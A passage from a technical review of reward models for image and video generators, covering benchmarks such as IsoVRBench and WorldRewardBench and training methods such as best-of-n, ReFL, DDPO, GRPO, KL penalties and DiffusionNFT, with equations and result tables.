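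| Generator | Before training | HPSv3, best | HPSv3, final | HPSv3++, best | HPSv3++, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 94.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87.0% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| SDXL | 86.9% | 87.1% | 80.3% | 87.3% | 83.1% |

HPSv3++ has a clear advantage with FLUX.1-dev late in training, when a reward model designed to handle changing pictures should help. With SDXL it only slows the decline, and with Qwen-Image it finishes slightly behind HPSv3. These results do not support the paper's claim that HPSv3++ consistently improves GenEval scores.

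People saw a larger difference. Twelve annotators compared pictures for 100 prompts from two versions of Qwen-Image, one trained with each reward model, and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. This is the strongest result in the paper because neither the label filter nor the spread target can produce it directly. But the team used fairly aggressive training settings and reports that the visual differences are less obvious with milder ones. The two reward models also differ in their VLM, data and conditioning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

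The new labels all come from one generator, so I expect them to become outdated as the old ones did. Voting sites can collect votes on new generators as they appear, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a reward model trained on such votes.

### From photographs to generated pictures

Real pictures are useful when developers want to strengthen a single attribute, such as an oil-painting style, because large collections already exist. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) identifies two difficulties with using them. Generated pictures may be very different from anything in the real collection, and the real pictures with the attribute may also differ from the others in content. For example, if most of the oil paintings show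 landscapes, a reward model can learn to reward landscapes.

Their method, GARM, uses the generator to decide which real pictures matter most. It first makes pairs of pictures from the same prompt and the same random seed, one with the attribute requested and one without. These generated pictures serve as reference points. For each real picture $x$, the method then measures the average distance to its $k$ nearest reference points in a set $A$:

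$$d_A(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{kNN}(x,A)}\big(1 - h(x)\cdot h(u)\big)$$

where $h$ is a normalised description of the picture in the generator's compressed internal format. A real picture counts as close if this distance is within a limit based on how far the reference points lie from each other.

The real pictures keep their original labels, but the method changes how often training uses them. Only 585 real oil paintings are close to the generated ones, but they make up 38% of the training samples. The method removes pictures labelled as lacking the attribute if they are close only to generated pictures that have it, because their labels may be wrong. It also looks for pictures without the attribute that resemble an oil painting in subject, scene and layout, so that content predicts the label less well. It keeps more distant pictures for variety.

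Weng and colleagues trained reward models on different versions of the data and used each to train the same generator. The table gives the average strength of the attribute in the resulting pictures or clips, as percentiles of what the untrained generator produces on request:

| Training data for the reward model | Muscular | Oil painting | Vintage faded | Anime video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 51.8 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 59.3 |
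| All real examples | 57.3 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| Generated examples only | 55.0 | 67.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| Real, matched to the generator | 59.2 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 |
| Real, matched in content | 57.4 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| GARM, with both kinds of matching | 62.9 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 68.7 |

Matching to the generator alone changes the result by less than 3 points in either direction. GARM does better than unmatched real data on all three image attributes, most clearly on muscular bodies, but only about as well on anime video. For these attributes, the gap between real and generated pictures seems to be a small problem.

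Training only on generated examples removes the gap completely, but it works worst on all three image attributes. This may be because the labels record what the prompt requested. If the generator draws a weak version of the attribute, the reward model learns to accept it.

Weng and colleagues measured attribute strength with separate models that they had also trained on real pictures, and used the same models to choose which version of each trained generator to keep. These models face the same shift from real to generated pictures that GARM is meant to correct, and the researchers did not check them against human ratings. They also limited how much a very high score can count, to guard against over-optimisation. GARM needs an attribute that a prompt can switch on or off. This is simple for an oil-painting style, but there is no obvious equivalent for overall human preference.

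## Whether video reward models perceive motion and the order of events

A clip can fail even if every frame would make a good picture. Objects may jitter, a face may change from one second to the next, or a dropped apple may rise. Events may also happen in the wrong order. If a user asks for someone cracking an egg and then whisking it, a clip that shows the whisking first contains everything in the prompt but is not what the user wanted. A reward model can detect such faults only if it compares frames and uses their order.

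### Sampled frames and separate scores

Video reward models normally receive a sample of frames instead of the whole clip. VideoReward, which adds a scoring head to the small VLM Qwen2-VL-2B, takes two frames per second, so it misses any flicker between them. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* reports that sampling frames at a constant interval worked better for judging motion than taking a fixed number per clip. That makes sense, because a fixed number would be spaced further apart in a longer clip, making the same walk look faster.

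The training data consist of 182,000 pairs of clips generated from 16,000 prompts. For each pair, annotators chose a winner or a tie on each of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The two clips always came from different generators, so a reward model trained on these pairs could learn the generator-identity shortcut.

VideoReward produces its three scores at three marker tokens, each of which can use only the input before it. The markers for visual quality and motion come after the frames but before the prompt, and the marker for text alignment comes after both. The developers chose this layout so that a clip's visual and motion scores would not depend on the prompt, but it means the motion score cannot reflect the user's request. If a user asks for the jerky movement of an old silent film, only the text alignment score can reward the jerkiness, while the motion score will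 probably penalise it.

The training loss also allows for ties. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with a constant $\theta$ greater than 1:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B - \log\theta\big)$$

Swapping the two scores gives the probability that people prefer B, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With the developers' choice of $\theta=5$, two clips with equal scores have a 67% chance of a tie, and a clip must score 1.61 points higher than the other to have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss had often given clearly different scores to clips that people considered equal.

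Ties are especially common for motion. On VideoGen-RewardBench, random scores reach 59% accuracy on motion when ties count. The evaluation uses the tie threshold that gives the highest accuracy, which for random scores apparently means calling every pair a tie. If so, annotators saw no difference in motion in about 59% of the pairs, compared with 47% for visual quality and 37% for text alignment. Three older video reward models also get 59% on motion, and VideoReward gets 66%. Without ties, VideoReward gets 74.7% on motion, close to its accuracy on visual quality (75.7%) and text alignment (72.2%). Some of that accuracy on motion may come from other cues, because clips from different generators differ in much more than their motion.

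VideoScore2 writes an analysis of the clip before it rates visual quality, text alignment and physical consistency. It has no separate motion score. Smoothness counts towards visual quality, the sequence of events towards text alignment, and abrupt changes towards physical consistency. On He et al.'s own test set, VideoScore2 exactly matched the human rating of physical consistency 39.1% of the time, barely more often than the older VideoScore v1.1 at 38.9%. He et al. acknowledge that VideoScore2 still struggles with physics and common sense.

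VisionReward scores videos the same way it scores images, using a fine-tuned version of the VLM CogVLM2-Video to answer the yes-or-no questions. Xu and colleagues report that it predicts preferences 17.2% more accurately than VideoScore.

### Eight ways to spoil a clip

IsoVRBench, the October 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests much more directly whether such models use motion. The team took clips from the open generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B and made an altered version of each, so that the original should win by construction. There are eight kinds of alteration, with 1,000 pairs for each. The team tested nine reward models and two general VLMs prompted as judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B. If a reward model has separate scores, the test uses the one that matches the alteration, such as VideoReward's motion score for shuffled clips. The table gives the share of pairs in which the original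 won, with ties counted as errors:

| Altered clip | VideoReward | Best reward model | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments in a new order | 60.8% | 60.8% | 58.9% | 100% |
| Frames held, so that motion stutters | 71.6% | 71.6% | 64.7% | 93% |
| New motion between fixed frames | 84.7% | 84.7% | 57.5% | 100% |
| One attribute of the prompt changed or removed | 74.1% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 98% |
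| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 77.1% | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 73.6% | 76.3% | 69.6% | 98% |
| Weaker generator, 5 billion parameters | 77.9% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 98% |
| Weaker generator, 1.3 billion parameters | 64.9% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 100% |

The shuffled clips contain the same frames as the originals, and on them the best reward model is only 11 points above guessing. PickScore, which scores frames one at a time and so cannot use their order, gets 45.0%. Even when ties are left out, three of the models made for video do no better than guessing: LiFT, a reward model from 2024 (43.0%), VisionReward (47.4%) and UnifiedReward-Flex (48.5%). VideoScore2 gets 54.0%. PickScore still has the second-highest average of the nine reward models over all eight alterations, 69.7%, because it is good at recognising a weaker generator's frames. A reward model can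 therefore have a high average without being able to judge order at all.

Some models prefer the stuttering clip. VideoScore v1.1 picks the smooth original in only 39.9% of the pairs where it has a preference. It takes 48 frames per clip, so many neighbouring frames in a stuttering clip are identical. A model that has learned to reward consistency between frames might score such clips highly, although Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

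The human figures come from only 45 pairs per alteration. A perfect score on 45 pairs is compatible with a true rate as low as about 92%, which is still far above 60.8%. Raters could also call a tie, and did so on all 64 control pairs, which showed the same clip twice.

The 60.8% comes from shuffled versions of the 1,000 clips with the most motion, which Li and colleagues used because a new order would be hard to see in a nearly still scene. Reward models would probably do worse on ordinary clips, but so would people. A shuffled clip also jumps wherever two segments meet, so viewers can notice that something is wrong without following the events. The reward models therefore miss a fault that is quite easy to see. The test does not cover the egg example, where every movement is smooth and only the order of the actions is wrong.

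Accuracy also depends on how strongly the team altered the clips. When they compared clips made with 50 denoising steps to clips made with 16 steps instead of 8, the accuracy of eight of the nine reward models fell by 7 to 14 points. Such choices may explain some of the differences between rows of the table, but not the difference between shuffled clips and clips from a weaker generator, since people found both very easy to judge.

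One of the checks on the altered clips also casts doubt on human labels that rate visual quality separately from motion. Replacing the motion between fixed frames should leave the quality of each frame unchanged, and when raters compared single frames, they judged 41 of 45 pairs equal. But when they rated the visual quality of whole clips, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they chose a winner, because the poor motion had lowered their rating of how the altered clip looked. VideoReward's visual-quality labels also come from people who watched whole clips, so they probably partly reflect motion too.

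### More frames, and other benchmarks

To check whether the models fail because they receive too few frames, Li and colleagues repeated the two tests that reuse the original frames, giving the models 4, 8, 16, 32 and 48 frames per clip, up to each model's limit. Going from four frames to the maximum raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on stuttering clips and 1.5 points on shuffled ones.

These averages hide some substantial gains. On stuttering clips, VideoReward, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each improved by between 16 and 25 points from four frames to their best frame count. On shuffled clips, only VideoReward improved much, by 16.9 points to 66.1%, the best result of any model at any frame count. Its accuracy was at chance with four frames, which cannot cover all six segments of a clip. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each lost more than six points on shuffled clips as the number of frames rose.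 So for most models, the problem seems to be how they use the frames they get. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and scored each clip separately, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current models or about judges that compare two clips side by side.

Published benchmarks would not have revealed the failure. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on shuffled clips had rank correlations between −0.15 and +0.37 with five other benchmarks, none distinguishable from zero. The two UnifiedReward models have the highest accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench but score 53.1% and 48.5% on shuffled clips without ties. Even TempCompass and TemporalBench, which test whether models understand time in video, did not predict the result. Both have a model choose between captions for one clip, which it may be able to do by recognising objects and actions in single frames.

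With only nine models, a moderate correlation could easily be missed. The failure to predict is also specific to the order of events. Accuracy on stuttering clips correlated at +0.73 with VideoGen-RewardBench scores, so that benchmark seems to favour models that detect jerky motion.

### Training on the altered clips

Since the alterations need no human labels, Li and colleagues could produce 160,000 more pairs, on which they trained two reward models with VideoReward's design. IsoVRM-Q2 started from the plain Qwen2-VL-2B. IsoVRM-VR started from the already trained VideoReward, so it also benefits from human labels. On shuffled clips from new prompts, IsoVRM-Q2 reached 84.9% and IsoVRM-VR reached 89.5%.

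This shows that a small model given two frames per second can learn to detect shuffling, but the test used new prompts with the same kinds of alteration as in training. Both models scored at least 99% on six of the eight kinds. One of these six was clips made with fewer denoising steps, where people picked the original only 84% of the time, so the models must be detecting traces that viewers often miss or do not mind.

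Benchmarks with human labels are a better test of whether the training transfers. Leaving out ties, the accuracies are:

| Benchmark | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

IsoVRM-VR's clear improvement is on VBench-2.0, where it gains 7.2 points across 11,029 pairs, but its 2.6-point lead on MJ-Bench-Video amounts to three pairs out of 116.

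The gain on VBench-2.0 may come from a preference for stronger generators rather than better perception of motion. The benchmark compares four generators of unequal quality, and three of the eight alterations train a model to prefer a strong generator to a weak one. Kling wins 81.2% of its comparisons when IsoVRM-VR judges them and 64.6% when people do, while CogVideo wins 9.7% and 28.1%, respectively. Exaggerating the gap between the best and worst generators in this way can raise accuracy without better judgment of individual clips. Leaving out the weaker-generator pairs lowered IsoVRM-Q2's score by less than two points on the other three benchmarks, but Li and colleagues do not report this check for VBench-2.0.

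They then trained the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B with each of the three reward models and asked people to compare the results. Raters preferred the IsoVRM-VR version to the VideoReward version in 57.1% of 240 judgments, and the IsoVRM-Q2 version to the VideoReward version in 56.2%. These leads are small. The margin of error on each percentage is 6 to 11 points, depending on how independent the three judgments for each prompt were, so the true leads could be close to zero. Raters also preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 version to the IsoVRM-VR version 54.6% of the time, although IsoVRM-VR is the more accurate reward model on all four benchmarks. The study did not compare any of these versions with the generator as it was before this training.

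VBench-2.0 also has automatic tests of 18 properties of a generator. Those most relevant to motion did not improve:

| Property | Clips | Untrained | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the requested order | 181 | 19.9% | 17.1% | 17.7% | 13.8% |
| Plausible motion | 58 | 44.8% | 43.1% | 37.9% | 41.4% |
| Mechanics | 57 | 64.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 55.3% |
| Human anatomy | 264 | 84.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% | 87.7% |
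| Consistency between viewpoints | 97 | 30.7% | 33.4% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Average of all 18 | | 47.3% | 49.0% | 49.8% | 51.5% |

All three trained versions score below the untrained generator on order, plausible motion and mechanics. Many of these differences are within sampling error, but there is no sign of the improvement that better perception of order should bring. The higher averages depend heavily on the scores for consistency between viewpoints. Without those scores, the IsoVRM-Q2 version has a lower average than the VideoReward version, and the IsoVRM-VR version's lead shrinks from 2.6 points to about 0.6.

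A likely reason is that generators rarely produce clips with shuffled segments. A reward model's penalty for shuffling therefore affects all of a generator's clips about equally and gives training almost no signal. None of the eight alterations produces a smooth clip in which the actions happen in the wrong order. Pairs that contrast such a clip with one in the right order would be closer to what users ask for. One way to make them would be to swap two actions in a prompt and generate a clip from each version, as Li and colleagues already do with single attributes.

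### Judging what should happen next

Judging physical plausibility requires knowing what ought to happen, not just noticing a jump. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave video generators a starting picture and a question, such as what happens when someone quickly pulls a tablecloth away. Fifteen trained annotators rated the clips from 1 to 5 on reasoning, temporal consistency and aesthetics. The team weighted these ratings 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and used the combined scores to build WorldRewardBench, a set of about 6,000 preference pairs.

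These labels still mix physics with appearance, so a clip with a less plausible outcome can score higher. A clip rated 2 for reasoning and 5 on the other two qualities gets 3.8, while one rated 4 for reasoning and 3 on the others gets 3.4.

WorldRewardBench reports results only for prompted VLMs, not for trained reward models such as VideoReward. Excluding ties, Qwen3.5-9B was the most accurate judge at 74.4%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 71.4%. Judges were right on 89.1% of pairs whose ratings differed by more than 1.5 points, but on only 47.5% of pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.5. The 47.5% may include ties, so it is not necessarily worse than guessing. The pairs come from generators whose human Elo ratings range from 587 to 1471, so a judge can get many of them right by preferring the stronger generator.

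Wu and colleagues attribute one fault to frame sampling. People ranked the generator Seedance 2.0 first, but a judge that received eight frames per clip ranked two versions of Sora 2 above it. Sora's clips lasted 8 or 12 seconds, so eight frames covered more events, but eight frames could not show how smooth Seedance's motion was. But denser sampling did not make judges better at choosing between clips. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 73.1% of pairs with about ten frames and on 72.3% with four frames per second.

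Asking specific questions worked better than comparing pairs for ranking generators. A VLM answered several prepared questions about each clip, including some about the order and causes of events, and another model checked the answers. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.955 with the human ranking of 11 generators, compared with 0.804 for the judge that chose between pairs. This does not show that the questions would help in choosing between two clips from one generator.

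*RewardVerse* also breaks the judgment into parts, but its model writes the criteria itself. A VLM asked for a single rating from 1 to 5 gave nearly every clip a high one, with an average of 4.75, and rated both clips equally in 182 of 240 pairs. RewardVerse first writes five criteria with weights $w_k$, using only the prompt and the quality to be judged. It then receives the clip $y$ and scores each criterion:

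$$S(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\,c_k(y)$$

Here $c_k$ is the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The model writes the criteria before it receives the clip, so it cannot adjust them to give a bad clip a higher score. Training used only 480 preference pairs, 30 for each of 16 qualities.

RewardVerse's scores for the naturalness and plausibility of characters' movements had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.39 for VideoScore2. This lead could be partly luck, because there were only about 62 test clips per quality, and the rank correlations are closer, at 0.40 and 0.36. For continuity between shots, RewardVerse's correlation was 0.75. The next best, 0.59, came from an image-quality model that averages scores for separate frames and cannot use their order. People's ratings of continuity must therefore be partly predictable from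 how good the frames look, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a model follows events across shots.

On VideoGen-RewardBench, RewardVerse is about ten points less accurate than VideoReward on both visual quality and text alignment, though VideoReward was trained on far more data from many of the same generators. The RewardVerse paper reports no result for the benchmark's motion labels. Its test with a video generator does not show how well RewardVerse judges motion either, because the team trained the generator only for visual quality and evaluated 17-frame clips, which last about one second at that generator's usual frame rate.

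## How reward models are used to steer generators

Developers can use a reward model's score to choose or adjust individual outputs without changing the generator, or they can retrain the generator so that its outputs score higher. The methods below are ordered roughly from those that optimise the score least to those that optimise it most. Stronger optimisation produces outputs less like those the reward model was tested on.

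### Choosing the best of several outputs

Best-of-n selection draws $n$ outputs for the same prompt, each from fresh noise, and keeps the one with the highest score. Su and colleagues write it as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} r(x_i,c)$$

When the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates is selected, the selection pressure grows slowly with $n$. On average, the selected candidate scores higher than a share $n/(n+1)$ of the generator's outputs, which is 94% for $n=16$ and 99% for $n=128$. The generator could have produced that candidate without the selection step, so a flawed score can lead to a poor choice but can't create a new kind of fault.

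Best-of-$n$ needs a reward model that ranks the top few candidates correctly. Mistakes in ranking the bad candidates against each other don't change which candidate is selected. But a single candidate whose score is much too high can be selected over better ones, and a larger $n$ makes such an error more likely.

Even perfect ranking cannot select an output that satisfies the prompt if none of the candidates does. If the generator satisfies a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ outputs does so is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 16 outputs, this chance is 81% for $p=0.1$ but only 8% for $p=0.005$.

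### Optimising the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise $z$ and the prompt fix the picture completely. Instead of drawing new noise at random, software can therefore adjust one noise sample until its picture scores higher:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\big[\,r(G_\theta(z,c),c) - \lambda R(z)\,\big]$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the generator, $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is a penalty that grows as $z$ looks less like ordinary random noise. The software generates a picture, scores it, works out how each number in $z$ affects the score, changes $z$ a little and repeats. ReNO, a method from 2024, does this with generators that need only one denoising step, which limits the computation required. The generator's weights stay the same, so a bad reward harms only the picture being generated.

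This route needs a reward model that provides a usable gradient as well as a good ranking. It is still a research option in 2026 and may not be worth the extra effort. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) cites a comparison in which plain best-of-n matched several more elaborate search methods given equal time. In Bhatnagar's own test, searching near the noise of the best picture so far gained only 1.8 points with the same compute as best-of-16.

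### Passing the reward's gradient through the sampler

The same gradient can change the generator's weights $\theta$, so that the improvement carries over to other prompts:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}\,r(x_0,c)$$

The last factor gives the change to the finished picture $x_0$ that would raise its score fastest. The factor before it converts this into a change in the weights.

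ReFL, which appeared with ImageReward in 2023, runs the sampler normally to a random late step, estimates the finished picture in one jump, and passes the reward model's gradient back through that jump only. DRaFT and AlignProp, also from 2023, pass the gradient back through the sampling steps themselves. This takes a lot of memory, so both can limit the gradient to the last few steps. VADER extended the approach to video in 2024.

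All four need a score that changes smoothly with the picture. A count of detected objects, for example, has no useful gradient. Following the gradient must also change the picture in a way people would see as an improvement, and pair accuracy doesn't test this. A reward model could rank every pair of finished pictures correctly and still have a gradient that leads to faint patterns no viewer would notice.

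Current methods developed from these earlier ones, some of which are still in use. *RewardDance* (Wu et al., 2025) used ReFL to train ByteDance's Seedream and Seedance generators, and Weng and colleagues used VADER in November 2026.

### Policy gradients over denoising steps

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats each denoising step, from a noisy picture $x_t$ to a slightly cleaner one $x_{t-1}$, as a decision, and assigns a reward only after the last step. It does not use the reward's gradient.

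The probability of a finished picture is too hard to compute exactly, but the probability of one step is easy. The network predicts the average next picture and the sampler adds a known amount of random noise, so each step follows a normal distribution. DDPO raises the probability of every step in proportion to the final score:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

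The score enters only as a number, so any scorer will do, including an object detector or a VLM that answers in words.

DPOK, from the same month, adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Black and colleagues note that DPOK mostly involved training a separate model for each prompt, whereas they trained on up to 398 prompts at once. Both methods are now mainly of interest as precursors to later methods. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe both in *DanceGRPO* as unstable beyond small sets of prompts. They trained their own models on more than 10,000 prompts.

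### Group-relative updates

DDPO needs a baseline to determine whether a score is good for its prompt. A common approach is to train a second network to predict the expected score. A simpler alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to one prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeek's work on mathematics with language models. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied it to image and video generators in May 2025.

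For a group of $G$ pictures, each picture's "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group has four pictures with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.118, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Write $g_i$ for the change of weights that would make the denoising steps of picture $i$ more probable. The first update then moves the weights along

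$$\tfrac14\big(-1.34\,g_1 - 0.45\,g_2 + 0.45\,g_3 + 1.34\,g_4\big)$$

While generating the fourth picture, the sampler added random noise to the network's prediction at each step, and the picture turned out well. The update shifts the prediction towards that noise, so the generator becomes more likely to repeat what first happened by chance. For the first picture, the update shifts the prediction away from the noise added to it.

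Scores of 11, 12, 13 and 14 would produce the same update as scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Normalising scores within the group removes the reward model's arbitrary units and its arbitrary offset for each prompt, but it also removes any information about absolute quality. The least bad picture still gets +1.34 when all four fail the user's request, and training still pushes the generator away from two of the pictures when all four are excellent.

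Training usually takes several steps on the same pictures, so the method compares the current probability of a denoising step with its probability when the picture was made. With $\rho$ for that ratio, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

averaged over pictures and steps. With $\epsilon=0.2$, chosen here for illustration, the term for the fourth picture can rise from 1.34 to 1.61. Beyond that, making its steps even more probable earns nothing until the generator draws a new group.

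Flow models need one more change, because they normally follow a deterministic path from noise to picture. With no randomness after the start, there are no step probabilities to adjust. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replace the path with a random one that has the same distribution of pictures at every noise level:

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

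The last term, $\sigma_t\,dw$, is fresh noise, and the correction in the brackets compensates for it. The constant $a$ sets how much the generator explores. The reward rose slowly when $a$ was 0.1, and 0.7 worked well, but much larger values spoiled the pictures and earned no reward. Liu and colleagues also found that 10 denoising steps are enough during training, although the finished generator uses 40. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster.

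DanceGRPO uses the same idea but starts all outputs in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable. It also combines reward models by adding their advantages instead of their raw scores, which can have very different scales.

Xue and colleagues compared DanceGRPO with older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained once with HPS-v2.1, an update of HPSv2, as the reward and once with the CLIP score. Each column gives the score that the training maximised:

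| Method | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO, from preference pairs | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

The table measures how much each method raises the score, not how good the pictures are. ReFL raises it almost as much as the newer DanceGRPO, so DanceGRPO's advantage is mostly that it works with scorers that have no gradient and avoids the memory needed to pass a gradient through a video sampler.

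A reward model needs different strengths for group-relative training than for best-of-n sampling. Random scoring errors partly average out over thousands of groups, but a small consistent bias, such as a preference for smooth skin, shifts the generator the same way in every group, so its effect accumulates. The reward model must also stay reliable as the generator's outputs change during training.

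### The penalty for drifting from the original generator

Many training methods therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. In the form that Su and colleagues give, training looks for

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator and the KL divergence measures how far the trained generator's distribution of pictures has moved from it. For a single Flow-GRPO step, the penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two networks' velocities, $\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$, which is easy to compute. Clipping is a separate safeguard. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains, clipping limits the distance from the version that drew the current group, while the KL penalty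 limits the distance from the original generator.

If training could solve this problem exactly, the result would be

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two pictures that the original generator draws equally often, with scores that differ by 1. With $\beta=1$ the trained generator draws the higher-scored one 2.7 times as often, and with $\beta=0.1$ about 22,000 times as often. A picture that the original would never draw remains impossible at any $\beta$.

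Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty on three rewards: GenEval's object check, a check of rendered text, and PickScore. They then measured image quality with DeQA, an automatic quality score, and preference with ImageReward, on a different set of prompts:

| Training reward | Penalty | Score on the training task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
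| None (original generator) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Object check | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object check | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text check | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text check | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the two checks, the penalty preserved image quality and barely reduced task performance, though training took longer. This makes sense because an object check doesn't reward good-looking pictures, so something else has to protect their appearance.

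With PickScore, removing the penalty barely changed the scores, but the pictures converged on a single style and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. None of these measures detects this loss of variety, because each scores one picture at a time. This may also explain why Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without the penalty and leave it out by default.

The penalty reduces the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it. Bhatnagar examined the public Flow-GRPO generator, which its developers trained with a small penalty. By an automatic measure, 32 pictures it made for one prompt counted as 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 for the original generator.

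The penalty also preserves the original generator's habits whether they are useful or bad. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) identifies four colour prompts that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium never satisfied in 32 attempts. Training raised the average success rate on these prompts to 16% with the penalty and 73% without it. When asked for a purple bear, the original generator draws a purple toy, which the object check classifies as "teddy bear" and rejects. With the penalty, the trained generator keeps drawing toys. Many users would be happy with the toy, so here the penalty may be preserving a sensible interpretation that an overly literal reward rejects. But the penalty also preserves the original generator's mistake of colouring "a brown orange" orange.

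The penalty also doesn't correct errors in the reward. Training still favours images that the reward model overrates if they are close to what the original generator would produce. Weng and colleagues add that the penalty limits how far the generator moves from its original behaviour but doesn't define how much of a requested attribute is enough.

### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, introduced in September 2025, trains on finished pictures and doesn't need the probabilities of the denoising steps. It first converts the scores of a group into numbers between 0 and 1:

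$$q_i = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a scale of $Z=1.5$, the values are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The method then adds noise to each picture, as in ordinary pretraining, and minimises

$$q\,\lVert v_\theta^{+} - v\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,\lVert v_\theta^{-} - v\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the true velocity for that picture and noise. With $v_{\text{old}}$ for the network that made the pictures and a constant $\gamma$,

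$$v_\theta^{+} = (1-\gamma)v_{\text{old}} + \gamma v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^{-} = (1+\gamma)v_{\text{old}} - \gamma v_\theta$$

With $\gamma=1$ these become $v_\theta$ and its reflection through $v_{\text{old}}$. For the best picture, only the first term counts, so the network learns to reproduce that picture. For the worst picture, only the reflection is trained to reproduce it, which moves the network itself in the opposite direction. The bad pictures are essential because training on the good ones alone made the generator collapse.

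DiffusionNFT needs only finished pictures, so it can use any sampler, including fast deterministic ones. Zheng and colleagues report that it was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. It raised GenEval accuracy from 24% to 98% within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. The starting accuracy was low because classifier-free guidance was switched off, so part of the gain restores what guidance would have provided. DiffusionNFT places the same demands on the reward model as other group-relative training.

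### Learning from pairs without a separate reward model

Diffusion-DPO, from 2023, goes directly from preference pairs to the generator. It relies on the exact solution of the penalised problem above, which can be turned around to express the reward through the two generators:

$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

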